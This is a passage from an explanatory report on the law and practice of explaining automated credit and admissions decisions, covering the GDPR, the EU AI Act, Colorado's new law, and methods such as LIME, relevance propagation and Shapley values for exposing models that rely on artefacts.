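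An expert appointed by the second court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Providing a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty applies even when the company's process is complicated.

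If the car lender sent its rejected applicant the equation with its three numbers, she might still not know what to do. She would learn more from a sentence saying that she would have qualified with no missed payments. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it goes beyond the American notice, which need not include what would have changed the outcome.

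However, a counterfactual is harder to verify than a formula. CK had good reason to distrust what the agency told her, since the score it sent her contradicted the refusal. The court required the agency to explain the difference between the two results, and noted her separate right to see the data held about her and check them for errors. But she would need a regulator or a judge with access to the system to test whether the explanation matched the calculation.

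The Court of Justice held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

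This arrangement protects companies from having to publish their models, but it is slow. The judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court first found in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna. An explanation that late is of little use to someone who was trying to get a phone. The ruling helps later applicants more, if companies now answer them properly without a lawsuit.

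The GDPR route also has a large exception for decisions that people really make. If an admissions officer reads the whole file and uses a model's rating as one consideration, the decision does not rest solely on automated processing. The SCHUFA judgment narrows the exception by excluding cases where the rating effectively settles the outcome, but a refused student would have trouble proving that it did.

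### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap, because its right to an explanation does not depend on full automation. Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever used an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk and significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that determine admission to educational institutions.

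Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a European university that rejected a student on the basis of a model's rating could owe him an explanation even if a person signed the letter. The "main elements of the decision" that it must explain could also include the weight that staff gave to grades or an interview. Courts have yet to settle how much detail the phrase requires. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a borrower with a claim under the GDPR may gain little from it.

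A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is debatable whether that right is postponed too.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado has passed one of the broadest American laws on automated decisions. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a more sweeping 2024 law that had never taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in several fields, including lending and education.

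The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Institutions must tell people beforehand that they use such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal, they have 30 days to give a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. They must also say how to request more information, such as the name of the tool, its developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

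The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than default to the tool's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, but the Act does not expressly entitle the applicant to the same information. A student could learn that a named program rated his essay and that the rating counted, but not what lowered the rating.

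The Colorado Department of Law tried to go further in its draft rules. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the August draft required notices to state the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity", much as Regulation B does. The department revised the draft in October and adopted rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes the adopted rules without mentioning this requirement, so it is unclear whether they include it.

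Institutions also have to offer human review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Under the adopted rules, this depends on factors such as the possible harm to the person, the cost of a review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a request must support its decision with specific evidence. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to automated decisions about existing accounts, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) points out.

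Colorado does not fully exempt lenders, and a notice under federal law counts as the Colorado notice only if it meets Colorado's requirements. A lender can add a short statement that it used an automated tool and tell the borrower how to exercise her state rights. A Colorado borrower should then receive both the principal reasons for the refusal and an explanation of the tool's role.

The law may be slow to have any effect. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so refused applicants cannot sue under it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a breach first. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it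 until 14 days after the court decides that motion.

### What lenders and universities owe

| | Refused borrower | Refused student |
|---|---|---|
| **US federal law** | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | No comparable general duty |
| **Colorado, from 2027** | The tool's role, correction and human review, alongside the federal reasons | The tool's role, correction and human review, through existing student-record procedures |
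| **GDPR** | An explanation on request, including from a credit agency whose score is decisive | An explanation on request, if the decision was solely automated |
| **EU AI Act, Article 86** | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The gap is widest in the United States. A university there must not discriminate unlawfully, but no general federal law requires it to tell a refused applicant why it chose someone else. Colorado's law improves on this only a little, because it lets universities use the procedures they have set up under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on student records. That Act gives rights to an institution's current and former students, not to applicants who never enrolled, so the procedures may not have been designed for refused applicants.

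Public universities may be exempt from the law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the department said in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments. If that includes state universities, the duties would fall mainly on private ones.

The Act might not cover some of the tools that caused trouble in admissions either. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, as long as they produce no score, ranking or similar inference that influences the decision. The summaries planned at Syracuse could fit this description. So could software that copies grades from a transcript, even though a misread grade can lead to a refusal just as a low rating can. A percentile like the one Cortex displayed is harder to classify.

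A reason is less useful for planning to a refused student than to a refused borrower, which may justify treating admissions offices differently from lenders. Applicants compete for places, so a student is often refused because others were stronger, and nobody can tell him what would win him a place next year. Most students also apply only once, whereas a borrower may try again in six months.

The case for letting students correct errors still holds. An applicant to a hospital residency whose grades Cortex had misread could have corrected the mistake in minutes if she had seen them. Markey could have replaced the words "personal reasons" with a medical explanation. A refusal can also harm a student more than a borrower, who can often try another lender the same week. A sensible minimum would be for universities to show applicants the data and ratings that reviewers see, and to do so before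 the decision, when a correction can still help.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that explanations would give away their expensive models. Exact outputs could do so. The car lender's equation contains three unknown numbers, and a competitor with the exact probabilities for three suitably different files could solve for them. A notice that names two or three factors without weights reveals far less, and American lenders have sent such notices for decades without revealing their formulas.

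Counterfactual explanations reveal somewhat more, because each one shows a point where the decision changes. A rival who collected thousands could map much of the boundary between approval and refusal, but an applicant who learns only about her own file could not. The European arrangement lets a regulator or judge handle the harder cases. Colorado allows institutions to withhold trade secrets but requires them to tell the applicant that they have done so.

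Secrecy is therefore a reason to limit what an explanation contains, but not to withhold it entirely. It is a weaker reason for universities, which compete for students, because few could claim that their commercial survival depends on hiding how they rate an essay.

### Gaming the score

A more serious worry is that applicants who learn what counts will improve their records without becoming any less risky. A borrower could pay off her cards shortly before the lender checks them and then run the balances up again. A student who hears that long essays score well could pad his. If many people did this, the scores would become less accurate, and honest applicants would suffer.

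Whether acting on a stated reason counts as gaming depends largely on whether the factor itself makes repayment more likely. A borrower who permanently reduces her debts because a notice mentioned them has not gamed the score, and the lender should welcome the change. Padding an essay works only because the model gives higher scores for length instead of quality. Artefacts are often the easiest features to game, since an applicant can change them without improving what the model was supposed to measure. If publishing a reason would make a score unreliable, that is some evidence that the score relied on the wrong feature.

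The rule has exceptions. An applicant can misstate her income, which is relevant to a loan, and explaining in detail how a lender detects false statements would help fraudsters. Colorado's law therefore does not require disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud prevention.

American experience suggests that moderate disclosure does little harm. Lenders have told people for decades that missed payments and heavy card use count against them, yet Zhao and Cochran's logistic regression still ranked borrowers well. Nobody knows how much better it would have done without this disclosure. Reason codes are also vague enough to limit gaming, so precise counterfactuals for every applicant might have a larger effect.

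### People who give no reasons

Critics also ask why decisions made by models should have to be explained when human committees rarely explain theirs. The complaint is fair in admissions, where universities rejected people without explanation long before they had software, and a tired reader can be as arbitrary as any program. But the premise is wrong for American lenders, because Regulation B applies to loan officers as well as models, and the officers' reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's file that they actually reviewed.

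That double standard could equally justify asking more of committees. There are also reasons to start with models. A model repeats the same mistake on every file it processes, whereas a committee's habits vary between members and from year to year. Committee members can also be questioned about a decision, although their answers may be rationalisations they sincerely believe.

The staff time required is a better defence for universities. If staff spent five minutes on each of 20,000 refused applicants, they would need about 1,700 hours, roughly a fifth of what Virginia Tech expects its essay model to save. Writing a true and specific reason may take longer than five minutes, especially if the reader has to reopen the file. A university could reduce the time needed by having readers record their main reasons as they work, or by giving reasons only on request.

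Laws that apply only to automated decisions also give institutions an incentive to add a human reviewer who does little. Under the GDPR, a university might avoid the duty to explain by having an officer approve the model's ratings in bulk, and the applicant would be no better off. Colorado's August draft would have addressed this by presuming that a score influenced the decision if the decision-maker had seen the score and the outcome agreed with it, unless the institution could show otherwise. Universities would then have needed to keep evidence that their reviewers had exercised independent judgement.

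## The view that explanations are needed to find faults

Some researchers value explanations mainly because they let developers check what a model relies on before it makes decisions about real applicants. They argue that even a very high test score cannot replace this check.

### Why a high score is not enough

A test score measures how often a model is right, but not why. In the invented loan data, a model that relied on an artefact scored the same 95% as one that relied on a strong genuine signal.

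In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give a real example of a worse model getting the better score. They trained a classifier to tell whether messages from old internet discussion groups were about atheism or Christianity. It classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. Much of its success on the messages came from words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

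The researchers then removed many of these words by hand and retrained the classifier. The new version scored 88.6% on held-out messages and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who chose by held-out score would have picked the original classifier, which scored about five points higher on the messages but nearly 12 points lower on the web pages.

The web pages were an external test, and they exposed the fault without any explanation. But an external test shows only that a model fails, and the developer still has to work out what to repair. Lenders often lack suitable data for such a test, and the new data can contain the same artefact, as with chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

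### How the main methods work

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, explains one output at a time by fitting a simple model around it. To explain an essay's rating, the program makes several thousand copies of the essay and deletes a different random set of words from each. It runs the rating model on every copy. It then looks for a weighted sum, with one weight per word, that imitates the model's ratings as closely as possible. The weights are those that minimise

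Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's rating of it, g(z) is the rating that the weighted sum gives, and π(z) is a number that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. LIME keeps only a few words, perhaps ten, so that a person can read the result. With a photograph, it greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

LIME needs only a model's outputs, so a lender could use it on a model whose supplier keeps the details secret. But the weights LIME gives describe the model's behaviour near one case and may be wrong for another applicant. They can be wrong even for that case if the model is too irregular for a weighted sum to approximate.

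Layer-wise relevance propagation requires access to the network itself. It starts with the output and passes it back through the layers to the inputs. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the amount that unit j has received, zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and the denominator adds up the contributions from every unit that feeds into j. Suppose a small credit network gives a risk score of 10, with 6 points from latent feature A and 4 from latent feature B. Missed payments supplied two-thirds of A and a quarter of B, and card use supplied the rest. Missed payments then receive 4 + 1 = 5 points and card use receives 2 + 3 = 5, so the total is still 10. For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and their shares form a heatmap that is brightest where the pixels contributed most.

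Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method adds the features one at a time, measures how far each one moves the output, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. For example, a model might give a typical applicant a 10% risk of default. Low income alone raises this to 14%, missed payments alone to 20%, and both together to 30%.

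| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| **Income first** | 4 points | 16 points |
| **Missed payments first** | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7 points** | **13 points** |

The two shares sum to the full rise of 20 points, which is the method's main attraction. By themselves, the two facts add 4 and 10 points. The other six points arise only when both are present, and the method splits them equally. But a reader who sees "7 points for low income" would not learn that low income adds 4 points for someone who pays on time and 10 for someone who does not.

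With ten features there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually sample some of them or take advantage of the model's structure. Developers must also decide how to leave a feature out. They often fill in other applicants' values and average the outputs, so the shares depend partly on who those applicants are.

All three methods show what the model used, but not whether the model should have used it. If the first feature in the table were the version of the application form instead of low income, the same four risks would still give it 7 points. Someone who knows about lending would have to notice that the version of the form is no reason to expect a default.

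### Wolves, huskies and newsgroup messages

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then classified each of 60 further photographs as "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and as "husky" otherwise.

They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were correct, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches that had most influenced each answer, and answered the same questions again.

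| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the classifier** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Named snow or the background as a possible clue** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. However, no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from extra thought. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and 12 students had suspected the snow from them alone. The result shows that people can recognise an obvious artefact when an explanation points to it. Because the researchers had planted the snow, the result cannot be used to estimate how often explanations would uncover a fault in ordinary work.

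The newsgroup messages are closer to ordinary work, because nobody had planted the misleading words and many researchers had published classifiers for them without noticing the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who were not machine-learning experts and showed them explanations from the original and cleaned classifiers side by side. The participants were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. In another test, people read explanations from the original classifier and marked words to delete before the next round of training. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen.

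These participants could easily tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with God, but a credit analyst may not know whether a particular pattern of card payments should count against a borrower.

### A tag on the horse pictures

Researchers often call reliance on an artefact a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him and could not answer when he couldn't see them. One of the best-known cases in machine learning also involves horses.

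*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small visual patterns in different areas of a picture. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs, the two models scored almost the same for finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. Average precision is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain a horse above the rest.

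Heatmaps from relevance propagation showed a difference between the models that was not visible in their scores. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the older model's were often brightest at the bottom left, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The researchers checked this by editing some pictures. When they removed the tag, the older model no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model changed its answer from car to horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network. Researchers had used these photographs for nearly a decade without noticing the tag's effect.

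People had found the tag by examining heatmaps one at a time, which is too slow for a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It computes a heatmap for each picture, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, groups similar ones and picks out groups that are clearly separate from the rest. A person then has only a few groups to inspect. SpRAy found four groups for the older model's horse pictures. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

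The researchers already knew about the tag, so its reappearance was mainly a check that SpRAy worked. They also used SpRAy to find a fault in the deep network that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 types of object by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded other pictures with strips made by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures the strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat them as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the strips differently strongly affected its output. This is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse tag, because the researchers had created the artefact themselves and did not suspect it.

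*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies SpRAy to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, to search for more candidates. A separate group is only a candidate, because it may reflect a sensible difference between pictures. For example, a model can reasonably use different evidence for ships with sails and ships without them.

### X-rays from the pandemic

In 2020 several research groups reported deep networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington, Allen School, 2021).

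The usual training data made artefacts almost inevitable. In the researchers' copy, the 408 X-rays from COVID-19 patients came from an online collection of published figures and other web images, while all 112,120 negative X-rays came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly. The researchers also assembled a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, which they expected to have fewer such differences.

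DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other one. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset. Training on the Spanish data did not prevent this loss.

The researchers made heatmaps with Expected Gradients to learn what the networks were using. This method gradually turns reference X-rays into the one being examined and assigns each pixel its share of the resulting change in output. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label left and right. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. It changed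 the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it often added or removed markers as well.

They confirmed the finding by editing X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% in the negative image, but fell only from above 99.99% to about 99% in the positive one. The network must therefore have used other features of the positive image, whether or not they were genuine signs of disease. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect than the marker.

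Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team first saw performance drop on new data and then decided to pinpoint the causes, so explanations were not what first revealed the problem in this case. Anyone who knew how the datasets were put together would also have had good reason to suspect a problem.

The explanations did help the team see a limit of the external test. A patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it in either. Networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may therefore not have depended on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs account for only a minority of their networks' performance,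 though this is partly an inference because they did not measure how much each artefact contributed to the external score. They also conclude that developers should have to explain medical models before doctors use them.

### Models trained without labels

A fault in a foundation model can spread to every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in several image models.

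One was PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. The researchers used it to build a COVID-19 classifier from much the same sources as DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but labelled ten of the 25 negative images from the online collection as positive. A version of relevance propagation for pairs of images suggested that these errors arose because PubMedCLIP treated positive X-rays as similar partly on the basis of the writing on both.

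Counting the errors from each source would have exposed this problem without a heatmap, but only if somebody had recorded where each image came from. The heatmaps exposed it without that record. They also showed that the fault was in the foundation model, so a developer would know that replacing the classifier alone might not be enough.

CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, also relied on writing in pictures. A classifier built on it identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers pasted a logo onto every picture. They then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%. The fault was already known, as earlier work had reported that models used this logo to recognise garbage trucks. The repair still shows that an explanation can guide a correction.

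The study's most useful example for a lender may be a system for spotting factory defects. It learns from pictures of faultless products and flags any picture that differs too much from them. Heatmaps showed that it responded mostly to the defects but partly to very fine detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore tested it with better software for shrinking the pictures, which would remove such detail. The share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though picture quality had improved. Slightly blurring all pictures before they reached the system almost eliminated this increase.

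Few developers would have thought to test the software that shrinks pictures, but the heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to do so. Developers can use an explanation in this way to choose a test, which then shows whether the suspected fault matters.

Such faults may be common in this type of system. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found them in at least some cases for every detector it examined, although combining several detectors reduced them. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the faults they found less to the data than to how the models learn. CLIP, for instance, learns by matching pictures to captions, and text in a picture often helps it do this. If this explanation is right, collecting more pictures would not be enough to fix the faults.

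### Looking for faults in loan files and essays

These studies used pictures and newsgroup messages, but a lender could apply the same approach to loan files. It would compute Shapley values for thousands of past applicants and look for inputs that contributed heavily to the model's decisions but had no sensible connection with repayment. It could also group applicants with similar Shapley values, as SpRAy groups similar heatmaps. This might reveal a few hundred approvals that depended on something odd, such as the format in which a credit score was recorded.

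Leaked information should be among the easier faults to find with explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the answer. A developer would have trouble noticing this in the raw data but would see the number in the explanations. A debt-collection fee in a loan file would stand out in the same way.

Leakage spread across many columns would be harder to spot. In the Bondora loan records, 30 columns together revealed who had defaulted. If a model relied on them equally, each would receive about 3% of the total importance, and none would look suspicious in a ranking. A reviewer could add up the shares of all the columns filled in after the lending decision, but would first need to know which columns those were.

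An accurate explanation can also give false reassurance. At the invented lender with a branch and a website, Shapley values would correctly show that the model favoured branch applicants. A reviewer might well approve of this, since branch borrowers had defaulted less often. The explanation would not reveal that a loan officer at the branch had already turned away the riskiest applicants, because the model had no information about her work.

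For an essay model, LIME could show that a rare word or stock phrase had raised the rating. A heatmap of a scanned transcript could show that a model was using the school's letterhead instead of the grades. The effect of length is harder to detect. If every additional word raised the rating slightly, LIME would give hundreds of words a small weight each, and the ten words it listed would be nearly arbitrary. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with pictures. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the brown tint covers every patch. To detect the effect of length, the university would have to include word count among the possible explanations, and would probably do so only if it already suspected that length mattered.

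## The view that high-stakes models should be readable from the start

An explanation method such as LIME gives a simplified account of an opaque model, and that account can leave out the factor that most influences the model's output, such as the length of an essay. Some researchers conclude that lenders, courts and hospitals should not use models that need such an account. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that opaque models are rarely needed.

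### Why the explanation cannot always match the model

Suppose a bank explains an opaque model, f, with a simpler one, g. If g gave the same output as f for every applicant, the bank could use g and discard f. So if the bank needs f, g must give a different output for some applicants. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. One applicant in ten would then receive an explanation of a decision the bank did not make, and could not tell that the explanation was wrong.

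A simple model can also match a system's outputs while using different information. American courts use a commercial system called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race contributed to the formula's results, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so a formula could use race to imitate a system that used only age and criminal record. Rudin does not claim to know what COMPAS uses, because its owner keeps the calculation secret.

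This argument works best against a simple model that stands in for the whole of f. Shapley values, by contrast, only divide up one applicant's score, and a partial explanation can be true. Rudin replies that partial explanations often omit too much to be useful. For one photograph of a husky, the heatmap of evidence for "husky" looks almost the same as the heatmap of evidence for "flute". Both show which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it.

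She also has practical objections to large models. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Officials also cannot easily adjust an opaque score for facts missing from the file.

### A sum of curves

A traditional scorecard is readable, but its fixed weights cannot show that moderate card use may be the safest. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

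ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve for one input and can rise, fall or jump. The model is still a sum, so a person can read each input's contribution from a graph. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a version that adds a few terms fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) for pairs of inputs that matter in combination. A developer can display each pair as a coloured grid.

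The training program usually builds the curves from many small decision trees, each splitting on only one input. It then looks for pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining errors, and keeps as many pairs as improve predictions on cases it has held back.

An invented additive model with β₀ = −4.5 can score the woman who wants a car loan. Her two missed payments add 0.9, her heavy card use adds 0.6, and the combination adds another 0.3. The total is −2.7, which gives a default probability of 6.3%, the same as on the scorecard. The model calculates her risk from these contributions, so the bank does not have to estimate them afterwards. If she missed the payments because she was in hospital, a loan officer could set the 0.9 and the 0.3 to zero, which would bring her risk to 2.0%, under the bank's 3% threshold.

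### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A program that learned if-then rules was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

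The pattern was real, because hospitals usually put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the care that had made them look low-risk.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

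Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma term again showed a lower risk. An expert could repair the model by deleting that term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. The researchers say the model allows such edits but do not report using an edited version on patients.

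The graphs also showed patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, Caruana says he believes the old network had also learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody knew because the rule program had not happened to produce a rule about it.

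The researchers found a fault in the records because the graph for heart rate had an odd shape. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was zero, the code for a rate that staff had not measured or had assumed was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A held-out test would not have revealed this, because the test patients' records used the same code.

An edited model would probably score slightly worse on a held-out test, since the asthma patients in the test had also received intensive care. Whether to edit it depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care. A hospital has to repair it before using it to choose treatment.

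### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin's explanation for why a readable model can compete with an opaque one relies on the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the definition as

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance. The set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one, and two members may use quite different inputs.

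*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a Rashomon set must contain a simple model. It treats each possible model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every region of a certain size contains at least one simple model. A Rashomon set large enough to hold one such region therefore includes a simple model, and a set that holds several separate regions includes several. Measuring the set directly is very hard, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several different kinds of model and, as a rule of thumb, concluding that the set is probably large if they all score about the same.

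*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large sets of similarly accurate models to noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the inputs cannot predict. Loan repayment is noisy because it depends partly on events after the lending decision, such as losing a job, that the borrower's file cannot record. A model that ignores fine distinctions between files therefore loses little accuracy. The effect may be weaker when there is less noise. When identifying a bird from a clear photograph, there is usually one right answer, and a small detail may determine it.

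The argument makes a readable model likely but does not guarantee one. It fails if simple models cannot closely imitate the complex ones, and a program may struggle to find the simple model even if it exists. One approach is to minimise

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that CORELS, a program of this kind, found three rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS. COMPAS is not a learned model, so this comparison does not show how well the rules would predict compared with a good network.

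A large Rashomon set also makes underspecification possible, since it can include both models that rely on an artefact and models that do not. Restricting the choice to readable models lets a developer see which inputs each candidate uses before picking one, though it does not remove the models that rely on an artefact.

### The cost in accuracy

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, ran a competition that served as a public test of Rudin's claim. It gave entrants data on home equity loans and told them to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a recognition prize. She reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) later showed that a single decision tree could match the opaque models on the same data.

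FinRegLab found larger gaps. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained several models to predict credit card defaults from a national credit bureau's records. The table shows their results alongside those from the competition, the hospital data and Zhao and Cochran.

| Data | Readable model (AUC) | Opaque model (AUC) | Opaque model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
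| **FICO home equity loans** | Decision tree, 0.790 | Several, about the same | About 0 |
| **Pneumonia deaths** | Additive with pairs, 0.858 | Boosting, 0.849 | −0.008 |
| **Return to hospital within 30 days** | Additive with pairs, 0.783 | Boosting, 0.784 | Under 0.001 |
| **New accounts, 2018–19 (Zhao and Cochran)** | Logistic regression, 0.865 | XGBoost, 0.883 | 0.018 |
| **Credit cards (Blattner and colleagues)** | Logistic regression, 0.820 | XGBoost, 0.871 | 0.051 |

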